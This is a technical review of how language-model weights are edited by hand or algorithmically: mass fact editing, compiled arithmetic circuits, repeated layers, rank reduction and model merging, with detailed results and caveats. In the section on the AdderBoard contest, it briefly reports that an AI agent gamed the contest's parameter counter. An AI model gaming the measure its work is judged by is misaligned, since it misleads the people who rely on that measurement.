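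The next table gives results for the MEMIT version of the rule on Qwen3-8B. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions on many subjects.

| Score (%) | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact is the top answer | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Same, with the prompt reworded | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Original answer to an unrelated prompt is the top answer | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
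| Sentiment classification | 83.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| MMLU | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

The scores for unrelated prompts are low mostly because the test is strict. Even SERAC, a method that does not change the model's weights, scored only 21.6% on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B.

Thousands of weight edits can also outperform some alternatives. After 10,000 edits with the AlphaEdit version of the rule, a single model gave the new answer for 71.4% of reworded prompts. The rate was 51.2% for a method that puts worked examples in the prompt and 13.8% for one that stores edits in an external memory.

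### Which changes do the damage

Growth of the norm does not explain why a model loses general abilities in particular. Zhang and colleagues looked for the answer in the structure of the weight matrices. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. Each part measures how far the input lies along one direction v, multiplies the result by σ, and sends it out along another direction u. The directions v are all at right angles to one another, as are the directions u.

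In the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B, the strongest directions, whose σ values made up 5% of the total, alone recovered 62.6% of the model's performance on four language tests. This is weak evidence, because most of these tests offer two choices and guessing earns a fair score. A second experiment gives stronger evidence by adding random changes of equal size to different groups of directions. Performance dropped sharply when the changes were made to the strongest directions but barely changed when they were made to the weakest.

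Editing damages the same directions. During 2,000 MEMIT edits made in rounds of 100, the strongest directions gradually turned until they were almost at right angles to their original orientation, and the model's abilities collapsed.

Zhang and colleagues' method, REVIVE, filters each update before adding it to the weights. It rewrites the update as a sum of terms αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ and deletes every term whose uᵢ or vⱼ is a protected direction. The protected directions are the strongest ones, whose σ values together account for up to 10% of the total. For a 2×2 matrix whose strongest input and output directions both lie along the first axis, the filter would keep only the bottom-right entry of an update.

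The filter works with several editors. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, plain MEMIT gave the edited answer 0.1% of the time, and MEMIT with REVIVE gave it 83.5% of the time. With REVIVE, the GPT-J norm reached 163 instead of 20,947. The filter limits both the size and the direction of the changes, so this result alone doesn't show which matters more, but the experiment with equal-sized random changes suggests that direction matters a lot.

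In these tests AlphaEdit without the filter lasted until about 8,000 edits, far longer than in the tests by Liu and colleagues. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues applied 100 edits per round, so 8,000 edits took only 80 updates. The number of edits a method can handle is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 20,000 CounterFact edits. With AlphaEdit and REVIVE together, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.5% of cases. But for similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, the right answer was the more probable one in only 57.7% of cases, compared with 89.7% before editing (chance is 50%). REVIVE prevents collapse, but the model still kept only about 86% of its performance on the general language tests after 10,000 edits. The full set of 19,086 ZsRE edits did much less harm, with accuracy on unrelated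 questions at 31.3%, compared with 31.8% in the unedited model.

### Edits written as free text

The edits described so far each replace one short answer, but most knowledge comes as longer passages, which are much harder to add. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edited 500 passages into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one at a time. With two existing methods, AnyEdit and RECT, scores on three language tests fell to nearly zero within 100 edits. MOSE, Xu and colleagues' method, lost much of its accuracy by 200 edits and nearly all of it by 500.

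MOSE's failure shows that keeping the norm fixed does not guarantee harmless edits. MOSE multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix rather than adding a change to it. This rotates or reflects the outputs but keeps their lengths the same, so the norm cannot change. Multiplying W by −1 also leaves the norm unchanged, yet it reverses every output. Xu and colleagues did report, however, that MOSE kept 95.7% of general abilities in their own tests.

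A passage needs many keys and values, which is probably one reason for the early collapse. AnyEdit cuts the text into chunks and edits at the last token of each. ManiEdit chooses where to cut using the score kᵀΣ⁻¹k, where Σ is the average of kkᵀ over existing keys. The score is high when a key lies in directions that are rare among existing keys. A correction disturbs existing knowledge by at least its squared length divided by this score. If Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the minimum disturbance from the same correction is a quarter as large at the key (0, 1) as at (1, 0). ManiEdit also penalises changes in directions that existing keys use heavily, and projects each edit away from the keys of earlier edits.

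After 500 edits, the model's scores on the same three tests stayed within about one percentage point of their original values, but it reproduced the passages only loosely. On one benchmark, its answers scored 39 out of 100 for overlap in wording with the target text and 77 for similarity in meaning.

### Editing a memory built for the purpose

Another way to limit interference is to store the edited facts in a separate part of the model. Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, have a large lookup table of trained vectors alongside the usual layers. Each vector belongs to a short sequence of tokens, and the model reads it only when that sequence appears in the text. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits facts by changing only this table. This is still a weight edit, because the vectors are trained weights.

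EngramEdit first has the model write several versions of the sentence that states the fact, because different wordings look up different vectors. It then finds one shift to the memory's output that produces the new answer across all of them. Finally, it works out how much of the shift each table entry should supply. If the matrix A records which sentence uses which entry (1 for yes, 0 for no) and B holds the required shifts, the changes U are

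U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB.

This is least squares with a penalty, as in MEMIT. The diagonal matrix Λ more heavily penalizes changes to entries for short or common phrases, which many unrelated sentences also use.

Cai and colleagues tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, 99.5% of the edits worked, and they held for 97.0% of reworded prompts. Accuracy on unrelated prompts fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests, with the largest drop in recognising paraphrases. Switching off the table changes for one fact mostly restored the old answer, while switching off the same number of other changes had no effect.

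The model was also better at reasoning with the edited facts. When it could write out its reasoning, it correctly answered nearly three times as many questions on MQuAKE, the benchmark of chained questions, as it did with the best competing editor. Cai and colleagues suggest that each written step can trigger the lookup for the next fact, so it would not matter if that fact were stored in a layer the model had already passed.

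The results come from one model and depend on its architecture, which stores much of the model's factual memory in a table separate from general processing. Most models have no such table, and adding one would require more than editing weights.

### Whether harmless edits add up to a more capable model

Most of the general tests in these studies are meant to detect damage, so an unchanged score counts as success, but they can also give some idea of whether edits help. CounterFact is no use for this because its facts are false, but Gupta and colleagues note that ZsRE's are true. When Liu and colleagues put 10,000 ZsRE facts into Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score went from 73.5% after the first 1,000 edits to a high of 75.5%, then fell to 70.5%. The scores show no steady gain. They are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions, so changes of this size could be due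 to chance.

The closest thing to a broader improvement appears in the EngramEdit comparisons. Before editing, LongCat-Flash-Lite answered 41.6% of the unrelated ZsRE questions correctly. After 2,000 edits, it answered 49.9% with UnKE, which trains selected layers, and 44.4% with MoEEdit, which solves for its weight changes much as MEMIT does. Cai and colleagues found that part of the rise came from questions the model had previously got wrong. With EngramEdit itself, accuracy fell to 38.3%.

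A plausible explanation is that thousands of short questions with short answers taught the model the format of the test, since facts about one set of subjects are unlikely to have taught it facts about another. ZsRE edits do seem to depend on format. Gupta and colleagues found that a model successfully edited with questions failed to give the answer about 70% of the time when it had to complete a sentence instead. If this explanation is right, the gain is elicitation, meaning that the model already knew the answers and became better at giving them in the expected form. Repeating the experiment with false answers in the same format would help settle this. If accuracy on unrelated questions still rose, the format would be responsible.

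A rough calculation also suggests that the edits contain too little information for a large general gain. If each answer is one of about 1,000 plausible names, an edit supplies about 10 bits, and 10,000 edits supply about 12 kilobytes. The same facts written as 12-token sentences would take about 120,000 tokens, which fits in the prompt of many current models.

Facts can still add more capability than their size suggests if many tasks depend on them. To measure this, researchers could edit several thousand true facts from one technical field into a model and test it on problems that require combining them. They could compare the results with those from putting the same facts in the prompt instead.

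## Writing an algorithm into the weights by hand

Methods for editing facts offer no clear way to install a skill such as long division. An alternative is to start from a known algorithm and work out weights that implement it. People have done this for tiny transformers built from scratch and, more recently, for circuits added to pretrained language models.

### The smallest transformer that can add

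In February 2026, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters (weights and any other adjustable numbers), and Codex produced one with 1,644. He then turned the task into a public contest called AdderBoard, which ranks trained networks separately from those whose weights someone set by hand. By late February, entrants had reached 311 parameters by training and 36 by hand. By April, the records were 62 for trained networks and 10 for hand-set ones.

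Smaller networks exist outside that ranking. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a five-parameter adder that also passed every test. An AI agent read the contest rules and designed it in eight minutes, for $1.05.

These totals depend on what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts a number once even if the network uses it in many places, and it ignores fixed position encodings, which mark each token's place. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains that the 36-parameter adder has 95 parameters if every non-zero entry counts, and that looser conventions and small changes could bring the total to about 12. The designer's *TinyAdder* files include a nine-parameter version that he admits is "pushing the rules". Paradigm's rival contest, described in *About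 the Addition Competition*, is stricter and also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants. In the session after the five-parameter design, the *Infinity Machine* agent gamed the parameter counter.

Part of the difficulty is that a designer can move information from the weights into the architecture. For example, a position encoding that repeats every 11 positions adds nothing to the parameter count under AdderBoard's rules, but it already contains the distance between matching digits.

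### How a hand-built adder works

An adder has to pair up matching digits, add each pair and pass on the carries. One 130-parameter entry on the board does this with one layer, two attention heads (each with its own query, key and value matrices) and a position encoding that repeats every 11 positions. A network with these parts can work as follows if it reads and writes the units digit first.

The input is ten digits, a plus sign, ten more digits and an equals sign, so matching digits are 11 positions apart. Both digits in a pair have the same position signal. One attention head attends to the two digits with the current column's signal and returns their average, which the network doubles to get their sum.

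The second head does the same for the previous column, and the network subtracts the answer digit it has just written there. If that column produced no carry, the difference is 0, or −1 if the column had itself received a carry. If it did produce one, the difference is 10 or 9. Any threshold between 0 and 9 therefore detects the carry. The network adds the carry to the current column's sum and subtracts 10 if the total is 10 or more. For 58 + 67, the steps are:

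| Column | Digits | Difference in the previous column | Carry | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 and 7 | none | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Tens | 5 and 6 | 8 + 7 − 5 = 10 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 0 and 0 | 5 + 6 − 2 = 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two neurons can make each yes-or-no decision. If σ(a) is a when a is positive and 0 otherwise, then σ(s − 9) − σ(s − 10) is 0 for every whole number s up to 9 and 1 for every larger whole number. Both decisions fit in one feed-forward layer because the total reaches 10 exactly when the column's sum plus a tenth of the difference exceeds 9.5.

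Finally, the network has to turn its result t into a choice among ten tokens. It gives each digit d the score 2dt − d². This equals t² − (t − d)², which is highest when d = t.

The 36-parameter adder holds the entire sum in a single internal number instead of working column by column. It weights each digit ten times as heavily as the digit to its right, then reads off the answer from the left. The internal number needs 11 decimal digits of precision, and 32-bit arithmetic provides about seven, so the designer used double precision.

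### Why training misses the smallest solutions

A designer who knows the algorithm can write down the weights directly, while gradient descent has to reach them step by step. The 36-parameter adder's designer doubts that training could find his solution, because its very large output scores would make training unstable and almost nobody trains in double precision. Ziming Liu estimated in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that about ten parameters should be enough for a design that replaces attention with weights in the ratio 1:10:100. But that ratio is hard to learn, and some neurons get stuck at zero. The network he managed to train had 181 parameters.

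Long carries are also rare in random training data. A column passes on an incoming carry only if its two digits sum to 9, which happens in one random column in ten, so a carry crosses five given columns in a row in only about one in 100,000 random sums. In Zarechnev's early experiments with 75 parameters, only about one in ten training runs produced a network that could add. He then filled most of the early training data with long carries and gradually phased them out, and all three runs of a 74-parameter network succeeded.

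The record-setting trained models also contain a lot of hand design. Zarechnev fixed the position encoding himself and borrowed one of his parameter-saving tricks from a hand-coded entry. Because the contest rewards only small size, its results can't show whether scale beats hand design in general. With a few thousand parameters, an AI agent could train a perfect adder without any of this hand design.

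### Compiling programs into weights

Working out weights by hand is impractical for longer programs, so researchers have written compilers that do it. RASP (2021) is a small programming language whose operations match what attention and feed-forward layers can do. Tracr (2023) translates RASP programs into transformer weights. ALTA (2025) added loops by compiling programs for a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) still lists program size and the range of operations as significant limits.

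Another option is to compile an interpreter once and then supply programs as tokens. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that the company Percepta built this way, which runs C programs for millions of steps. An interpreter has to look up values in memory, and *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) explains that Percepta does this with keys that lie on a parabola. If address j has the key (2j, −j²) and a request for address i has the query (i, 1), their dot product is 2ij − j², which is highest when j = i. The adder uses the same formula to pick its output digit. Because the keys lie in a plane, a geometric search can find the best match without checking every earlier position.

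Percepta's transformer is a dedicated machine and can't hold a conversation. Later projects, Qwenputer and QwenPU, compiled a processor into extra layers of the language model Qwen3.5-4B, but programs run slowly on it. In *LM2*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) calculate that when QwenPU runs a tiny story-writing model, Qwen has to process about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story. They instead compiled a story model directly into layers added to Qwen3.5-0.8B. This version needs one token per character.

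This speed had drawbacks. The host's number format represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, so Chawla and Dhiman had to train a story model that uses small whole numbers throughout. That model needed 1.145 bits per character to predict unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for the model that QwenPU runs (lower is better). The circuit takes up 40 layers, compared with the host's own 24, and the combined file is 18.1 GB, while the host's 0.8 billion weights alone would fill about 1.6 GB.

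### Adding a circuit to a pretrained model

The designer of a network built from scratch decides what every entry of the vector means, but a pretrained model already uses all of its directions. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) proves that clearing some of them for a circuit always loses information unless further training recovers it. He therefore lengthened the vectors, adding 1,140 entries to the existing 2,560 in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B.

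The next obstacle is normalisation. Before each attention or feed-forward part, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Extra zeros lower the root mean square, which makes the normalised original entries too large, so Sah multiplies them by √(2,560/3,700), or about 0.83. The scaling also varies from token to token by a factor of more than 250, which is a more serious problem because a stored 7 might become 0.7 or 70.

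Sah's solution is to store a fixed reference number next to each value. Normalisation scales the reference r and the value v equally, so v/r stays the same. A feed-forward layer has no division operation, but in these models each neuron multiplies two quantities, one of which first passes through the function SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This makes it possible to use the identity

v/r = (12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr)(−eᵘv) du,

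where u runs over all real numbers. Substituting t = eᵘr turns the integral into v/r times the integral of t/(eᵗ + 1) from zero to infinity, which is π²/12. A few dozen neurons at evenly spaced values of u approximate it closely.

With circuits built this way, Granite got 99.17% of six-digit arithmetic problems right, and Qwen3.5 4B got all of them right. With LoRA fine-tuning on 12,800 examples, Granite got 42.2% right and Qwen3.5 4B got 61.7%.

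Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Don't Train It, Write It*, using an AI agent, Claude Code, to write circuits into small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. The agent added attention heads and neurons to existing layers and almost never changed the original weights. Adding a neuron is equivalent to widening a matrix with zeros and then editing them, so this is a weight edit in a broad sense. The circuits also need some extra code, because each has a gate that multiplies its output by zero unless the prompt has the expected form.

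Qwen writes the highest digit first, so its adder can't get carries from digits it has already written. One of the circuits first checks the form of the prompt and measures the length of the numbers. It then fetches the two digits of the current column and looks ahead at the lower columns to work out which create a carry and which only pass one on. The agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but all ten adders it wrote were right on every test sum up to 30 digits. A LoRA trained on 25,600 examples scored 13.0% on numbers of 13 to 20 digits and zero on longer ones, though there are better training methods for generalising to longer inputs.

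The adders look ahead only a limited distance, so a run of five to eight columns that each sum to 9 can make them fail. The 3,000 random sums in each test probably did not include even a run of five.

The table shows results for other circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The prompts tried on the unmodified model included step-by-step reasoning and, except for multiplication, an explanation of the algorithm.

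| Task | Unmodified model, best prompt | LoRA | Written circuits | LoRA, reworded task | Written circuits, reworded task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow seven objects as people swap them | 18.4% | 80.9% | 99.2% | 28.5% | 92.7% |
| Work out who is lying | 83.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 55.8% | 100% |
| Decide whether a walk ends where it began | 80.8% | 95.1% | 100% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Multiply numbers too long for the original model | 0.3% | 1.3% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

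For three of these tasks, the agent had a manual describing designs that had worked before. For the walking task, it got only a statement of what to compute, and one of its five attempts in Qwen ran out of time.

The circuits, combined in one model, raised Qwen's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 19.95 to 41.05. The version of Qwen with seven billion weights scores about 35. The whole gain came from six of the 24 tasks, and the scores on the other 18 didn't change. The model also gave the same answers as before to 15,845 questions from other tests.

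Following seven objects counts as a new capability under the test of many attempts and better prompts, because the original model stayed close to chance (14%) whatever the prompt. The edit also works on problems the agent never saw, so it is more than a patch. But the capability is very narrow. The rewordings in the table follow patterns the agent knew in advance, and an earlier object-tracking circuit written without that knowledge scored only 25% to 31% on reworded problems. Exact circuits can also be fragile. When run on a laptop, three of the five multiplication circuits in Qwen failed on an example that all five had solved on the original hardware.

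### Compared with a calculator

Language models can do exact arithmetic on numbers of any practical length by calling a calculator or running a short program, and this needs no new weights. A built-in circuit is useful mainly when a model has to run without outside tools or when calling one would be too slow.

Even perfect arithmetic may not help much with larger problems. Rivadeneira Quintero's adder works only on questions in its own format, so he estimated its potential by giving Qwen2.5-1.5B an external calculator for sums and differences. The model's accuracy on GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with large numbers, rose from 23.5% to 28.25%, and to 32.0% when the calculator handled all four operations. An arithmetic circuit can't fix most of the remaining errors, which must come from choosing the wrong calculation.

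The same comparison applies to the reasoning tasks. Rivadeneira Quintero cites Turnstyle, a system that scores 100% on object tracking and lie detection with an ordinary parser and solver outside the weights. An algorithm that someone can write into weights can usually run as a normal program too, and most of what makes language models useful has no known algorithm. The designer of the 36-parameter adder gave writing poetry as an example of something they could not hand code.

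A circuit in the weights would offer more than a calculator if the rest of the model could use it as a step in its reasoning, however the problem is worded. So far this seems to require training. *IGC* (2025) built a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned the model on synthetic problems to use it. The paper also describes how to include the calculator from the start of pretraining, so that the model could learn to use arithmetic as a subroutine in harder problems.

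## Repeating, removing and merging trained parts

A weight edit can also reuse what training has already produced, by running some of a model's layers twice, deleting parts of its weight matrices, or adding changes that another model learned. These edits need little understanding of the network, and some have raised scores on broad tests. It is harder to tell where the improvement comes from, since extra computation, less noise and training done elsewhere can all raise a score.

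### Running the middle layers twice

In 2024, the developer David Noel Ng took a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, and repeated a block of seven middle layers. Each token's vector passed through layers 45 to 51 twice before continuing through the remaining layers. Ng did no training, and the longer model took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Saving a second copy of the seven layers in the model file would give the same network, so this is a weight edit in a broad sense.

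| Leaderboard test | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.63 | 79.96 | −2.0% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.33 | 58.77 | +2.5% |
| Hard competition maths (MATH, level 5) | 36.03 | 38.97 | +8.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 17.45 | 17.90 | +2.6% |
| Multi-step reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 20.15 | 23.72 | +17.7% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.3% |
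| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +2.6% |

The average rose by only 1.1 points, so most of the winning score came from the starting model. The gain on MuSR looks large because the starting score was low. Because MuSR has 756 questions and the leaderboard rescales scores so that guessing earns about zero, the extra 3.6 points represent roughly 18 more correct answers.

Ng chose the block by comparing 3,241 possible layouts on two small tests of his own, one of arithmetic estimates and one of emotional intelligence. He didn't use the leaderboard tests to choose it, so luck in selecting from thousands of layouts can't easily explain the gains on those tests. In 2026 he reported that repeating middle layers also helped a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B.

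A 2026 forum post, *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, describes a replication with larger gains on Devstral-24B. Running layers 12 to 14 twice raised accuracy on logical deduction from 0.22 to 0.76, on GSM8K's school maths problems from 0.48 to 0.64, and on a programming test from 0.72 to 0.78. Each test had 50 questions, so the gains were 27, 8 and 3 questions. The gain in logical deduction is far too big to be sampling error, but the other two could be.

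However, the low starting scores are suspicious. Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, scored 68% on GSM8K in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026). The Devstral score uses strict marking, which accepts answers only in a set format, so the repeated layers may have helped the model format its answers. One reader of the post argued that repetition can only break things, and might help by disabling some effect of post-training that had made the model reason worse. In either case, the edit would be eliciting an ability the model already had.

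### Why plain repetition usually does harm

Controlled studies of smaller models mostly found that plain repetition makes them worse. Lys and colleagues tried every possible block of layers in Gemma 2 2B, running each block three times, and every version scored below the original on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, ran seven layers of Qwen3-8B twice, and accuracy on the maths problems of MATH-500 fell from 76.3% to 54.0%. Performance probably drops because the later layers receive vectors unlike any they processed in training. Ng's model may have done better because seven layers make up only 9% of its depth, compared with 19% in Qwen3-8B, but these experiments don't isolate that factor.

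Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, proposed a gentler form of repetition. A block of layers adds an update F(x) to its input x, so one pass gives x + F(x), and plain repetition adds a second full update. The damped version instead takes K smaller steps,

x ← x + F(x)/K,

and averages the result with the output of a single ordinary pass. Suppose that F(x) = 0.5x and the input is 1. One ordinary pass gives 1.5 and two plain passes give 2.25, but two half-steps give 1.25 and then 1.5625, which is much closer to what the next layer expects.

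The idea comes from solving differential equations numerically, where smaller steps follow a curve more accurately. This explains why damping does less harm than plain repetition, but not why it should help. Training fitted the later layers to the result of one full step, so a more accurate solution need not be a better input for them. In a tiny network that Chen and colleagues trained as a demonstration, two damped steps raised the error from 0.015 to 0.36, while plain repetition raised it to 2.88.

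Damping worked somewhat better in real language models. Across 45 combinations of model and test, it raised the score by more than 0.3 points in 27 cases, changed it by less than 0.3 points in 12 and lowered it in six. The largest gain on a main test was 2.64 points, on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The most reliable evidence comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, because Chen and colleagues fixed the settings for that model before running any test. Its accuracy rose by between 0.2 and 1.1 points on all eight tests that measured accuracy.

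Lys and colleagues got similar results by averaging the repeated states with the original one. Gemma 2 2B improved from 25.0% to 26.4% on GSM8K, a gain about as large as the standard error of either score, and results for Llama 3 8B were mixed. They also tried replacing the effect of the extra passes with random noise of the same size. This usually did worse than the extra passes themselves, which suggests that those passes do some useful computation.

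### What the extra computation buys

Running m of a model's N layers again multiplies the computation per token by about (N + m)/N. For Ng's model that is 87/80, or about 9% more. A fair test therefore compares repeating layers with other uses of the same amount of computation, and Sukthanker and Cameron made several such comparisons.

With damped repetition, which used about 25% more compute per token, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500. Neither change was statistically significant. The unmodified Qwen3-14B scored 80.2% on MATH-500 and took about 1.3 times as long as the 8B model with repetition, so a larger model was a better use of time for anyone with enough memory for it.

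They also lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with and without repeated layers, on the same 33 million tokens. Before fine-tuning, a version with repeated layers had beaten the original by 3.3 points on GSM8K. Afterwards, the two models were within one point of each other on every benchmark, because training had raised both by about the same amount. A short training run on the ordinary network could therefore produce most of the gain from repetition.

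In a very small model, part of the benefit of repeating layers came from finishing more answers. Sukthanker and Cameron fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B with and without a repeated block, and repetition raised its average on two maths tests from 43.9% to 48.2%. But the model often kept reasoning until it reached its output limit. A rule that ended the reasoning in time raised the score of the version without repetition to 54.2%. When both versions used the rule, the one with repetition still scored about two points higher, so a little of the gain came from better reasoning.

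Some developers duplicate layers and then train the longer model at length, but the gain from that includes whatever the new training teaches.

### Small tests and lucky blocks

Searches for the best block often use tests too small to support their conclusions. In *CircuitProbe*, Panuganti (2026) tried twelve blocks in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Repeating the best one raised the score on a short reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, figures that match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17. On a broader benchmark of 250 questions, repetition lowered the same model's score from 52.8% to 47.2%.

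The standard error of a score near 30% on 17 questions is about 11 points. If twelve blocks changed the score at random, the best result would typically be about 18 points above average. A 41-point rise is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the loss on the larger benchmark shows that the improvement was specific to the short test. Panuganti's explanation is that repetition strengthens some kinds of reasoning but disrupts skills such as following instructions and formatting.

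Panuganti also concluded that repetition helps models of up to three billion weights and harms those of seven billion or more. The smaller models gained between 0.4 and 10 points on the 250 questions. However, the unmodified versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.0% and 50.4% on this benchmark. Since the 1.5B model is much weaker, the scores must depend heavily on something besides reasoning, perhaps the way each model words its answers.

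Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, studied this more systematically in four Pythia models with up to one billion weights. They repeated one layer at a time and measured the effect on ten language and reasoning tasks. Repeating a layer from the first tenth of the network raised scores by an average of 8.8% in relative terms. Repeating middle layers had mixed results, and repeating late layers tended to lower scores. The effect depended more on the task than on model size.

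They looked for a mechanism in Pythia 160M, using a task where the model has to pick the odd word out of a list. After they repeated the first layer, the other words paid less attention to the odd one, which makes it easier to tell apart from them. Accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.34, but that is only about eight more correct answers on the task's 86 questions. They also analysed only questions that the edit had fixed, which leaves open whether attention changed the same way on questions where the edit didn't help.

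Researchers disagree about which layers to repeat. Eyal and colleagues favour the first layers, and Panuganti favours blocks that start 10% to 25% of the way through the network. In Qwen3-8B, Sukthanker and Cameron found that repeating a block of seven layers destroyed the model if the block started within the first seven layers, even with damping. The three studies of damped repetition all favour a region near the middle. The disagreement is probably partly because some studies repeat one layer and others repeat several, but it is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that every model has a compact "reasoning circuit" that works better when run twice.

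Choosing a different layout for each question produces much larger apparent gains. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025), a search program skipped, repeated and reordered layers, and found a layout that gave the right answer for more than 60% of the questions the original model had got wrong. But the program could only recognise a successful layout by checking against the right answer. Some of the successes could also be due to chance, since four random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 68% of the time. To turn these results into a usable gain, a program would have to predict the right layout from the question alone.

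### Removing weights that get in the way

Deleting part of a weight matrix can also raise a model's score. Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced the best-known method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), in *The Truth Is in There* (2023). Like REVIVE, LASER uses singular value decomposition to split a matrix into simple terms, but it keeps only the largest few. For the 4,096-by-16,384 feed-forward matrix described earlier, keeping 1% of the terms leaves 41 of 4,096, which can be stored as about 840,000 numbers instead of 67 million.

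On GPT-J, this raised accuracy at recalling the true facts behind CounterFact from about 13% to 24%. The most helpful cuts were usually in the feed-forward parts of late layers. When Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only the small terms they had deleted, it often gave a wrong answer of the right type, or a common word. The weights already contained the correct fact, but those terms had been pushing the model towards other answers.

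*How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models* attributes this to global associations, which are links between words that hold on average whatever the context. In English, for example, "in" is often followed by "the". Suppose a model completing "Madrid is in" gives "Spain" a score of 2.0 and "the" a score of 2.5, of which 1.0 comes from the small terms. Deleting those terms lowers "the" to 1.5, so the model picks "Spain", whose score is unchanged. The paper finds that feed-forward layers in particular tend to store such associations, which is consistent with LASER helping most in those layers.

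This kind of improvement is elicitation. It also requires testing candidate edits on questions with known answers, because the best matrix and the best amount to delete from it vary by task.

A later method chooses what to delete by its effect on the loss instead of its size. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate the weights that store memorised text from those that support general computation. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upward when the weights move in some direction. For a matrix with input a, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The average curvature along the component uvᵀ is then roughly

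(average of (g·u)²) × (average of (a·v)²).

The component therefore matters if many inputs use the direction v and the loss is often sensitive to the output direction u.

A memorised passage produces high curvature for that passage but almost none for other text. Suppose one component has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, and another has a curvature of 100 on a single text and zero on the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.1, so the second component ranks far lower. Merullo and colleagues rewrote matrices as sums of such components and deleted those with low average curvature.

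The edit removed most of the models' ability to recite memorised text. Kellogg (2025), in *Surprising*, describes a chart from Goodfire, the company behind the research, that shows each score as a percentage of its original value. Recitation scores fell to between zero and 20%, maths scores to about 65% to 75%, and scores on questions about facts not supplied in the prompt to about 80% to 90%. The models largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions whose answers were in the prompt, and they scored slightly higher than before on a few logical reasoning tasks.

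Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* relates its work to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that models might do better with less memorised knowledge and more of a "cognitive core". The results give this only weak support. In the models tested so far, removing memorised material left logical reasoning mostly intact but barely improved it. It damaged arithmetic more than the recall of facts, perhaps because models store many small sums much as they store facts. Removing memorised material may still be useful for privacy or copyright.

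### Adding what another model learned

Merging can bring in abilities that the edited model never had, because some other model has already learned them. Its simplest form is task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023). Write θ for the complete list of a model's weights. Subtracting the base model from a fine-tuned version gives a task vector,

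τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base),

and adding a multiple of it to another model gives

θ(new) = θ(target) + λτ,

where the number λ sets the strength. The table follows two weights through the calculation with λ = 0.5.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Base model after maths fine-tuning | 0.58 | −0.26 |
| Task vector for maths | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| Base model after Japanese fine-tuning | 0.47 | −0.10 |
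| Japanese model plus half the maths vector | 0.51 | −0.13 |

Adding two sets of changes works when each has little effect on the other's inputs. If maths training changes a matrix W by A and Japanese training changes it by B, the merged matrix turns an input k into Wk + Ak + Bk. For a maths problem, the result is nearly the same as in the maths model if Bk is close to zero. Otherwise, the Japanese training interferes, just as an edit to one fact can disturb another. In a full network, the interference also changes the inputs to later layers, so people choose λ by testing several values.

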